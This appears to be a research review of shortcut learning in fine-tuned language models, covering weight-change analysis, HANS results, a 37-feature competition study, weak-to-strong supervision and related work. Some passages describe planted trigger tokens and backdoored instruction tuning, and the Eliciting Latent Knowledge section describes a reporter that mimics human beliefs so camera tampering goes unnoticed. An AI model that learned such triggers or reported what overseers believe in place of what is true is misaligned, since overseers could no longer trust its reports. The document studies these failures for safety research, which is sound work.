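
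Mendelson and Belinkov's probes test survival more directly. They measured the compression of grammatical properties before and after fine-tuning BERT on MNLI.

| Property | Random weights | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural object | 1.40 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Singular or plural subject | 1.39 | 2.11 | 1.83 |
| Tense | 1.48 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 1.39 | 2.41 | 1.61 |

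Fine-tuning preserved 95% of the pre-trained model's advantage over random weights for the object's number and about 60% for the subject's number and for tense, but only 22% for swapped words. These figures could overstate the loss, because the probes read only the single vector that BERT passes to its classifier, and other vectors may have kept more. Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers also partly retained unused features, which became harder to read during training but could still be read with above-chance accuracy.

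The wrapper view also implies a limit on what fine-tuning can add. Lovering and colleagues suggest that if pre-training has not made a feature extractable enough, fine-tuning may fail to make the model use it, and an easier cue can lead the model to ignore it. More examples in which both the feature and the cue predict the label would then help little, but a few in which the cue fails might help a lot.

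### Where the shortcut sits in the weights

If fine-tuning adds a limited change, it might be possible to find the shortcut in that change and remove it. The change in a weight matrix can be written as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

its singular value decomposition. Each term reads the activation along one direction, vᵢ, and writes along another, uᵢ, with a strength σᵢ. The terms run from the strongest to the weakest. Two papers from 2026 disagree about which end holds the shortcut.

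Sun and Troitskii place reliance on shortcuts among the weak terms, or tail. They fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets with known shortcuts, then kept only the strongest terms. They measured reliance as the accuracy gap between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails. Keeping 5–20% of the terms narrowed this gap by 23–68% in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The abstract reports up to a fivefold reduction, but a 68% reduction is closer to threefold.

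Keeping only the weakest terms or a random selection worked less well. But Sun and Troitskii chose the best cut-off for each combination from its measured results, which tends to make the reductions look larger. They also acknowledge that part of the effect may come from moving the model back towards its original state rather than from selectively removing the shortcut.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, place the shortcut in the strongest term instead. They used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that restricts ΔW to a small number of terms. Their theorem says that the strongest term's directions match the shortcut's, u and v, with

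|u₁ · u| |v₁ · v| ≥ 1 − 2T / (S√r) − a term that shrinks as the data grow,

where S is the average strength of the shortcut's push on the weights, T is that of the task, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the shortcut pushes five times as hard as the task and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 with plenty of data. The theorem assumes that the shortcut pushes in the same direction in every example and much harder than the task. Given those assumptions, it is no surprise that the shortcut dominates the strongest term, so the experiments have to show whether the assumptions hold.

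In one of these experiments, fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts shifted a model to the right on unrelated political topics. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took the strongest term from this run and repeated the training from the start, removing that term's component from every gradient. This cut the political drift by more than half, and the financial advice improved. The method prevents fine-tuning from building more reliance on those directions, but does not delete what the original model already stored along them.

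The two findings may describe different kinds of shortcut. A political slant runs through the whole dataset, so nearly every example changes the weights in the same direction, and the changes add up to one strong term. Overlapping words appear in only some examples and take many forms, which could spread their effect over many weak terms. The training method matters too, because Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA models relied on the shortcut about as much as ordinary fine-tuned models, whatever the number of terms.

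A shortcut could appear in the tail, among the weakest terms of the weight change, even if its cue is easy to extract. If the original model already represents the cue clearly, a small change to the weights may be enough to connect it to the answer, whereas a feature that is harder to extract may need a larger change. Researchers could test this by measuring each cue's extractability before fine-tuning and the strength of the terms that carry it afterwards.

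## Which feature larger models follow when the training data fit two

A larger model might follow the intended feature where a smaller one follows a cue, either because that feature is easier for it to extract or because it learns more from the rare examples where the cue fails. It might also do the opposite, since larger models are better at finding cues. Experiments support both outcomes, and much of the disagreement comes from what the training data contain besides the two features.

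### Word overlap as a shortcut

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, a test for errors caused by three shortcuts in this task. BERT makes a typical error of this kind when it predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". All three shortcuts usually give the right answer in MNLI, the dataset on which Mendelson and Belinkov also trained BERT.

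| Shortcut: the first sentence implies | Where it fails | MNLI examples for | MNLI examples against |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

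The counts in each row include those in the rows below it. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, so fewer than one in a thousand contradicts the overlap shortcut. The 261 that do are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right when the shortcut worked. When it failed, most of their scores were below 10%, while guessing would score 50%. BERT got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the second sentence swapped the first sentence's subject and object.

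The result still holds for models of that size. *UNMASK* (2026) fine-tuned BERT-base again, and the model scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the misleading overlap pairs, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

### Larger models and longer fine-tuning

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compares two sizes of several models after one and six passes through the training data. It measures reliance on word overlap as accuracy on pairs where that shortcut works minus accuracy on pairs where it fails. Each figure is the median of six runs.

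| Model | Passes | MNLI accuracy | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
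| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

After one pass, the larger RoBERTa was right on 81.4% of the misleading pairs and the smaller one on 9.7%, but their scores on the ordinary MNLI test differed by only 1.9 points.

However, the reliance measure overstates BERT-base's improvement. BERT-base's reliance fell from 93.7 to 18.5 with longer training, largely because the model became much worse on the pairs where the shortcut works. Its average accuracy over both kinds of pair rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, so it had stopped following the shortcut without learning much of the intended rule. RoBERTa-base did learn the rule, and its average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 87.4%.

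The pattern was weaker on other tasks. Bandel and colleagues also trained models to spot paraphrases and tested them on pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six passes through the training data, RoBERTa's reliance on word overlap was 68.2 in the base model and 70.9 in the large one. The best model for this task, ELECTRA-large, got only 42% of the misleading pairs right. On a third task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, the larger ELECTRA relied on overlap half as much as the smaller one, but longer training made almost no difference.

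*Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) covered a wider range of model sizes. Its HANS scores average the two kinds of pair, so a model that always follows the shortcut gets 50%.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
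| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0 | 82.1 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, the MNLI score rose by almost 13 points and the HANS score by only 2. From BERT-medium to BERT-base, MNLI rose by 4 points and HANS by 17. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, because ALBERT-base, which reuses its parameters and has only 11 million, matched BERT-base on HANS.

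The exact threshold is also uncertain. BERT-base scored 69.0% when Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned it with their own code, but 54.0% when they used a standard software library. Other published scores range from 50.0% to 62.5%. Changing the training code can therefore affect the score about as much as moving from BERT-medium to BERT-base. The advantage of large models over base models is more certain, since it appeared with both the library and their own code.

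### Learning from rare counterexamples

MNLI contains a few examples in which word overlap predicts the wrong label, and the larger models may have made better use of them, so these results do not show that larger models prefer meaning to word overlap when the data support both equally. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer fine-tuning stopped helping once those examples were removed.

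Bandel and colleagues looked for the source of this ability in pre-training. They sorted 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then compared the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa before any fine-tuning. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was only 4–8% lower for the large versions on the probable sentences but 15–33% lower on the improbable ones. This greater advantage on unusual text fits Huang and colleagues' finding that small models fail to retain what they learn from rare examples. But the comparison covers only two pairs of models, and it does not show that the same ability helped the large models on HANS.

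The mix of training examples can matter more than model size. Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on about 25% of MNLI, including many pairs that were hard for the model, and it did well on both MNLI and HANS. Adding another 13% of the data, which mostly supported the shortcuts, undid the gain on HANS. They found no subset that worked for BERT-base.

A model can also fall back on the shortcut when it is unsure. After fine-tuning the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, Bhargava and colleagues inserted random characters into 30% of the content words in hard pairs. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on pairs labelled "entailment" and fell by 29 points on contradictions. The insertions reduce the overlap between the sentences, so they should have made a model that relied on matching words less likely to answer "entailment". Bhargava and colleagues suggest that enough overlap remained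 for the model to use it once subtler patterns had become unreadable.

### Thirty-seven features in competition

To see which of two features a model follows, an experimenter has to remove every training example on which the features disagree. An August 2026 study did this for 37 features, and it produced the classifier that learned to separate Spanish from English instead of code from prose. The 37 include features of surface form (capital letters, a planted word), style (formality, hedging), structure (whether a text argues for a thesis) and safety (lying, harmful advice, sycophancy).

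For each pair of features, the researchers created four kinds of passage, such as Spanish code, Spanish prose, English code and English prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately. All four kinds drew on the same pool of topics. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B to label one kind X and another Y, and tested it on the remaining two. They were able to create passages for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each pair in both arrangements (Spanish code against English prose, then Spanish prose against English code), which gave 1,326 contests between features.

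They measured the outcome in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gives the label matching one feature rather than the other, averaged over the two test kinds. A result of 0 means no preference, and a result of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. They then gave each feature a single number, its strength s, chosen so that

result(A against B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Elo ratings in chess work the same way. For example, if language beat code by 6 and code beat lying by 4 (invented numbers), language should beat lying by 10.

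When the researchers refitted this simple model's strengths with one pair left out, it correctly predicted the winner of that pair in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for linear probes that averaged activations over the passage. If feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases under fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Differences in passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and a classifier based on vocabulary did so about 67% of the time.

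The strongest features included language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits throughout a passage. The weakest included lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI. In one contest, the model learned to separate emotional lies from unemotional truths. It then received an unemotional passage in which every sentence was absurdly false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. It grouped the passage with the unemotional truths, by a margin of 5.6.

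For well-separated pairs, models also followed the same features when the researchers trained them to behave differently on the two kinds of passage or trained them on preferences between answers. The ranking therefore isn't limited to classifiers with arbitrary labels, though these checks used an earlier set of 21 features.

Which of two features a model learns can't always be predicted from a single strength for each, because the result can depend on how the features are paired. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident, happy passages had one label and hedged, sad ones the other, but it learned confidence when confident, sad passages had one label and hedged, happy ones the other. When two features were about equally strong, the model learned neither in around 40% of runs and gave nearly every passage the same label.

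### Why a probe follows the larger shift

For probes, the additive rule follows from geometry. Suppose Spanish shifts the average activation by a vector **a** of length 3, and code shifts it by a vector **b** of length 2. The average activations, measured relative to English prose, are then 0 for English prose, **a** for Spanish prose, **b** for English code and **a** + **b** for Spanish code.

A mass-mean probe trained on Spanish code against English prose has the direction

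θ = **a** + **b**.

Its scores on the two kinds it has not seen are

Spanish prose: θ · **a** = 9 + **a** · **b**

English code: θ · **b** = 4 + **a** · **b**.

Spanish prose scores 9 + **a** · **b** and English code scores 4 + **a** · **b**. The overlap between the two features, **a** · **b**, cancels when the scores are subtracted, leaving a difference of 5. The threshold midway between the two training groups is 6.5 + **a** · **b**, so the probe sorts by language, putting Spanish prose with Spanish code and English code with English prose. In general, a feature's strength is the squared length of its shift, and the probe follows the feature with the longer shift.

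The reverse arrangement gives the same result. A probe trained on Spanish prose against English code has the direction **a** − **b**. It scores Spanish code at (**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = 5 and English prose at 0, with a threshold of 2.5, so it again classifies by language. This explains why the arrangement rarely mattered for probes. The argument is exact for mass-mean probes and approximate for the heavily penalized logistic probes in the study.

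Under this formula, a general improvement in readability need not change which feature wins. If a larger model doubled both shifts, the difference would be 36 − 16 = 20, and language would win by more. Code would overtake language only if its shift grew by a factor more than 1.5 times that of language. The accuracy of a probe trained on clean data depends on both the length of the shift and how much other variation lies along the probe's direction. A larger model could therefore lower the probe error for lying by representing it with less noise, without lengthening its shift relative to that of language.

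Fine-tuning is less predictable from the activations. Planted strings and other fixed marks were much stronger under fine-tuning than their average effect on the activations implied, perhaps because attention can pick out a single token that barely changes the average over a passage. Activation shifts at the final token, just before the model answers, correlated better with a feature's strength under fine-tuning than shifts averaged over the passage (rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.63). A probe on the averaged activations therefore does not reliably predict what a model will learn from fine-tuning when a cue occupies only a few tokens.

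### What changed at larger sizes

The researchers repeated 100 of the contests on four other models and compared each model's ranking of features with that of Qwen3-1.7B. Under fine-tuning, the rank correlation was 0.92 for Qwen3-8B and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B. For two models from other families, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, it was 0.86 and 0.87.

For probes, the rank correlations were 0.98–0.99 in all four models, so the order of features stayed almost unchanged across a 19-fold increase in size within the Qwen3 family. The order may have changed somewhat more under fine-tuning, where the correlation was lower at 32B than at 8B, but these estimates have wide margins of error. Rank correlations also don't measure whether the gaps between features narrowed.

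In a separate test on Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety features were stronger relative to other features under fine-tuning than they were in Qwen3-1.7B. The gain was large for harmfulness and smaller for the rest, which mostly stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Changes were generally smaller with probes. This is direct evidence that some abstract features become relatively stronger in a larger model, but the 27B model also belongs to a newer generation, so better training may explain part of the gain.

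Stating the intended feature in the prompt had a larger effect. When the instruction described the weaker feature and asked the model to ignore everything else, the fine-tuned model shifted towards that feature in most contests. In the 27B model, this worked well even for lying. Probe results on the averaged passage barely changed, although the passage tokens could attend to the instruction. Naming a feature evidently changed which information the model used for its answer much more than how it represented the passage.

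Fine-tuning was also more sensitive than probing to how obvious a feature was. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a lie, moved the result by an average of 3.7 under fine-tuning and 0.22 with probes. This reversed 58% of the near-ties under fine-tuning but only one of the 663 probe contests.

Counterexamples helped both methods, and the benefit depended on their number, not their share of the data. In another test, the researchers added a third kind of passage, labelled according to the weaker feature. The model then classified the fourth kind correctly in 69% of the pairs. It consistently failed when the features' original strengths differed by more than about 12.7, which happened mostly with lying and other safety behaviours.

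The researchers directed the experiments, but the coding tool Claude Code and an automated research system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did much of the work. They say nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and worries most about how the passages were generated. The main ranking deserves more trust than the result for any single pair, because it reappeared across models and training methods. There is much less evidence for the result on safety features at 27B.

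### Shortcuts in prompts

A model can also pick up a cue from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labelled reviews, with a common word or a neutral sentence added to those with one label. They then added the same text to test reviews with the opposite label. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell.

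| Model | Normal accuracy, film reviews | Fall with word | Fall with sentence | Fall with sentence, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. On film reviews, the largest OPT model lost the most accuracy of its family, but the loss did not rise steadily with size among the three smaller ones. On product reviews, the largest model lost the least of the four with the planted sentence but the most with the planted word (24.4 points). The striking contrast between the two GPT-2 models is easy to explain, because GPT-2 base scored at chance on film reviews even without a planted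 cue and so had apparently learned little from the examples.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with pairs from HANS. The next table gives accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs under three kinds of prompt.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Examples and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 40.0 | 75.3 | 34.9 |
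| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 42.2 | 48.5 | 51.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 40.7 | 3.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

The same three Llama models show no trend, a steep decline or a steady improvement with size, depending on the prompt. When the prompt contained only examples, the 70B model answered "entailment" for nearly every HANS pair. It was probably relying on word overlap rather than giving the same answer regardless of the input, because it scored 57.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where a constant answer would get about a third right. ChatGLM3-6B answered "entailment" for every HANS pair but scored only 35.6% on MNLI, so it was most likely giving a constant answer.

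GPT-4 sometimes followed the other shortcuts. Without examples, it got 73.5% of the misleading pairs right when the second sentence was an unbroken run of words from the first, and 80.0% when it was a complete clause from the first. GPT-4 and Llama-2 date from 2023, so these figures give only a rough lower bound for the leading models of 2026, which are unlikely to fail on the simplest overlap pairs.

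### Hindsight neglect

The clearest example of larger models following the wrong feature came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which performance worsens with scale. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 11 winning tasks. In one of them, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether accepting a bet was the right decision. The prompt first gives ten correctly labelled examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so the labels fit both the bet's expected value and its outcome.

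The final question separates the two. David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5. The expected value is

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.7 dollars,

so the bet was a mistake, but David happens to win. A model that follows the outcome says it was the right decision.

Small models answered at about chance. At around 10²² training operations, accuracy fell below chance because models began to pick up the pattern in the outcomes and apply it consistently. The decline continued up to the largest Anthropic and DeepMind models tested in the contest. Google's PaLM models also declined but recovered strongly at the largest size, and GPT-4 did well, whereas extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted further decline. The failure was therefore temporary in at least some families, and the task has been out of date as a test of leading models since 2023.

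When Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ambiguous reviews, it mostly followed sentiment, so prompted models do not always follow the cue. A large model can easily identify a review's sentiment, whereas judging a bet takes some arithmetic.

### Inserted tokens

Results from fine-tuning on data with a planted token are less reassuring about the effect of size. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) inserted tokens such as dates into training texts of one class and fine-tuned models with LoRA. One date per text was enough to control the predicted class. When all 25,000 test texts contained a date, a model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 to class 0, and a model trained with dates in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1. An ordinary model split the texts 14,003 to 10,997.

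Mateos Salles also measured the effect in models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, as accuracy on film reviews containing the helpful tokens minus accuracy on clean reviews. When the tokens made up 10% of the affected reviews and LoRA had its smallest capacity, the gap fell from 20.1 points in the smallest model to 1.0 in the largest. The gap may have shrunk because stronger models misclassify fewer clean reviews, and a token can raise accuracy only on reviews that the model would otherwise get wrong. The drop therefore does not establish that larger models are more robust. If a model classified 97% of clean reviews correctly, the gap could not exceed 3 points even if the model followed the token every time.

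A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points. It must have misclassified at least 12% of the clean reviews, a poor result for a model of its size, so it had probably come to rely partly on the token instead of sentiment. This supports Mateos Salles's conclusion that larger models are not immune. It does not show that vulnerability rises again with size, because the result comes from one model, which belongs to a different family and had a different length of training.

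*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) reported a similar result earlier, finding that planted training examples affected larger models more. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues planted cues such as irrelevant dates in either 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their results varied with the task and training method, and they describe the evidence for a possible advantage of larger models as inconclusive.

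However, models do not always learn planted cues from the examples in a prompt. When Mateos Salles added coloured patches and matching tokens to the examples shown to a vision-language model, a patch on the test image tended to lower the model's accuracy instead of raising it. The model had not learned which patch went with which class.

### How better detection produces both trends

McKenzie and colleagues offer an explanation that reconciles many of these results. A model that can detect neither the cue nor the intended feature guesses. A more capable model detects the cue, which is usually easier, and follows it. An even more capable model can also work out the intended feature and may follow that instead. They proposed these stages for tasks such as completing "A beagle is not a type of…", where a small model guesses, a larger one answers "dog", and an even larger one should notice the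 "not". The explanation fits hindsight neglect equally well.

Suppose a model follows the intended feature in a share I of the cases where the two conflict, follows the cue in a share C, and guesses between two answers in the rest. Its accuracy is

I + (1 − I − C)/2.

With invented shares for three sizes, this gives a fall followed by a rise.

| Model | Follows cue | Follows intended feature | Guesses | Accuracy |
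|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Large | 10% | 85% | 5% | 87.5% |

Reliance on shortcuts would appear to increase with scale in a study of small and medium models, but to decrease in a study of medium and large ones. BERT-base already detected word overlap and relied on it almost completely, so larger models could only do the same or improve. In the hindsight neglect task, the smallest models had not picked up the cue, so accuracy could still fall as models grew. For Llama-2 on HANS, step-by-step reasoning may have reversed the trend by helping the larger models work out what the sentences meant.

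A model can detect the intended feature without following it. The labels in these experiments are correct but ambiguous, so a model that follows the cue makes few or no training errors. Mateos Salles's inserted tokens always appeared with the same class, so no training example penalized even a 24-billion-parameter model for relying on them. In the experiments that compared 37 features against one another, the training data also contained no counterexamples, and the order of the features changed little with model size.

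Where larger models improved most, the data or the prompt usually contained a hint about the intended feature. MNLI included 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule, the hindsight neglect prompts included a question about whether the decision was right, and the 27B model was given an instruction that named the feature. Larger models may therefore differ from smaller ones more in how well they use such hints than in which features they prefer. Repeating Bandel and colleagues' comparison with the counterexamples removed from MNLI would test this. The larger models' advantage on HANS would disappear if it came from the counterexamples and remain if these models preferred the intended rule without them.

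## Learning from flawed labels

The film site's labels were ambiguous but correct. Real labels also contain mistakes, which often follow a pattern. Suppose the employee who labels the reviews misses sarcasm and marks "two glorious hours of watching paint dry" as positive. A model could learn the rule that a review is positive if the writer liked the film, or the rule that it is positive if the employee would think so. If a tenth of the reviews are sarcastic complaints, the first rule matches 90% of the labels and the second matches all of them.

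The better-fitting rule may still be harder to learn, and description length gives a rough way to weigh fit against difficulty. Someone who predicts the labels from sentiment must also correct for the employee's mistakes. If a share ε of the labels is wrong and sentiment gives no clue as to which, the corrections cost

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits per label, or 0.47 bits when ε is 0.1. Suppose sentiment takes 3,000 bits to learn and the employee's judgement takes 5,000. Sentiment is then the cheaper account of up to about 4,300 labels, and the employee's judgement is cheaper beyond that.

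If a larger model needs only a tenth as many bits for each feature, 300 and 500, the difference between them shrinks from 2,000 bits to 200. The employee's judgement then becomes the shorter description of the labels after only about 430 of them. The numbers are invented, and training does not literally minimize description length, but the example shows how an equal gain in readability can favour the wrong rule when the labels contain systematic mistakes.

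It doesn't help either if larger models favour abstract features, because what a hurried reader would conclude is also an abstract feature, though not the intended one.

### Translators and simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same competition in an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor network forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera, so the forecast could show a safe diamond when the real one is gone. The developers therefore train a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to label.

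The reporter might become a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own account of the situation into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in training if the labels are all correct, but the simulator fits the labels better if people make any mistakes. In use, the two give different answers when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

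Making the predictor larger could favour either the simulator or the translator. The simulator needs a model of how people reason, and its complexity doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator has to map the predictor's concepts onto human ones, which could become harder as the predictor grows. If the predictor represented atoms instead of objects, even finding the number of people in a room would take a long translation. The simulator might also become simpler, because a predictor trained on observations of people probably contains a model of them that the reporter could reuse.

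However, the translator can build on inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator has to work out the human's view separately. A penalty on computation might therefore favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues find that this penalty can also fail if the training cases require little inference, but they consider it more hopeful than a penalty on complexity.

Their method counts any conceivable failure against a training strategy, so it shows that training could produce the simulator, but not that it usually would. The falling error of truth probes doesn't show which outcome is more likely either, because the probes could be tracking common beliefs.

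### A strong model with a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this problem into an experiment at OpenAI by replacing the human labeller with a small model. They used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. First they fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. For a ceiling, they fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels instead. The performance gap recovered is

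PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

with all three scored against correct labels. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80% give a PGR of 0.5. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | share rises |
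| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models are close in size | share falls |
| Human preferences between ChatGPT answers | about 10%, rarely over 20% | little gain |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but larger students did not reliably recover more of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling. In chess, students trained by the smallest supervisors hardly improved with size, while the ceiling kept rising.

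Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. On a task with two possible answers, a student's accuracy is

a·g + (1 − a)(1 − h),

where a is the supervisor's accuracy and g and h are the shares of its correct and wrong labels that the student repeats. If a is 0.7 and g is 0.95, lowering h from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the student's accuracy from 72.5% to 81.5%. On such tasks, rejecting a wrong label is the same as being right, so the falling agreement restates part of the accuracy result. What it adds is that extra capacity did not go mainly into imitation. Students of every size still copied some mistakes.

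When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. This fits the idea that the correct concept is easier to learn, and that the student learns the supervisor's mistakes only after seeing more labels. On the language datasets, stopping each run at its best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

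Burns and colleagues had more success with an extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by reducing the student's agreement with the supervisor's mistakes. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, perhaps because their predictions were less reliable.

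### Flawed labels can make the correct concept more linear

On some of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues also tested how well a linear probe could predict the correct answer from the strong model's final activations.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original model, trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
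| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

A probe on the activations of a student model fine-tuned on flawed labels closed 60% of the gap between a probe on the original model and full fine-tuning. The student's probe did noticeably better than the student's answers, so its activations carried more information about the correct answer than its output did. Most of the supervisor's labels were right, which probably explains why training on them strengthened the correct concept.

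Burns and colleagues call a concept salient if the model represents it prominently, and suggest linear readability as one possible measure. By that measure, salience before training only partly predicts what a model can learn. The correct concept was only partly linear at the start, but training on flawed labels was enough to make it more linear.

Burns and colleagues did not probe for the supervisor's answers, which could have become more linear by a larger amount than the correct ones. They also probed only the final activations, where features are often harder to read than in earlier layers. Fine-tuning may therefore have carried forward information that was already linear in the middle of the network. The 78% probe also required correct labels, which a developer in this position wouldn't have.

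Burns and colleagues used a different intervention to raise salience without labels. Before training the student on the weak preference labels, they fine-tuned it to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people preferred. This improved the PGR by roughly 10–20 percentage points, which is some evidence that salience matters, but they didn't measure whether the preferences had become more readable.

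A feature can also be easy to read without being salient for the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method in which a model labels data without human help. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Any probe should detect the word "sun", a surface feature, but nothing in the task connected it to the quality of a poem.

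### Weak-to-strong learning during pre-training

If readability before fine-tuning matters, students should do better as pre-training makes the concept more linear. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using as students 154 checkpoints (copies saved at successive points in pre-training) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was to predict which of two answers people would find more helpful, or which was less harmful.

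Students from the earliest checkpoints, about the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones succeeded, and then their accuracy levelled off. Over the first 50 checkpoints, Yao and colleagues compared how well two measurements predicted a student's accuracy: the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels and the model's loss on ordinary text.

| Model and task | R² with probe accuracy | R² with loss |
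|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

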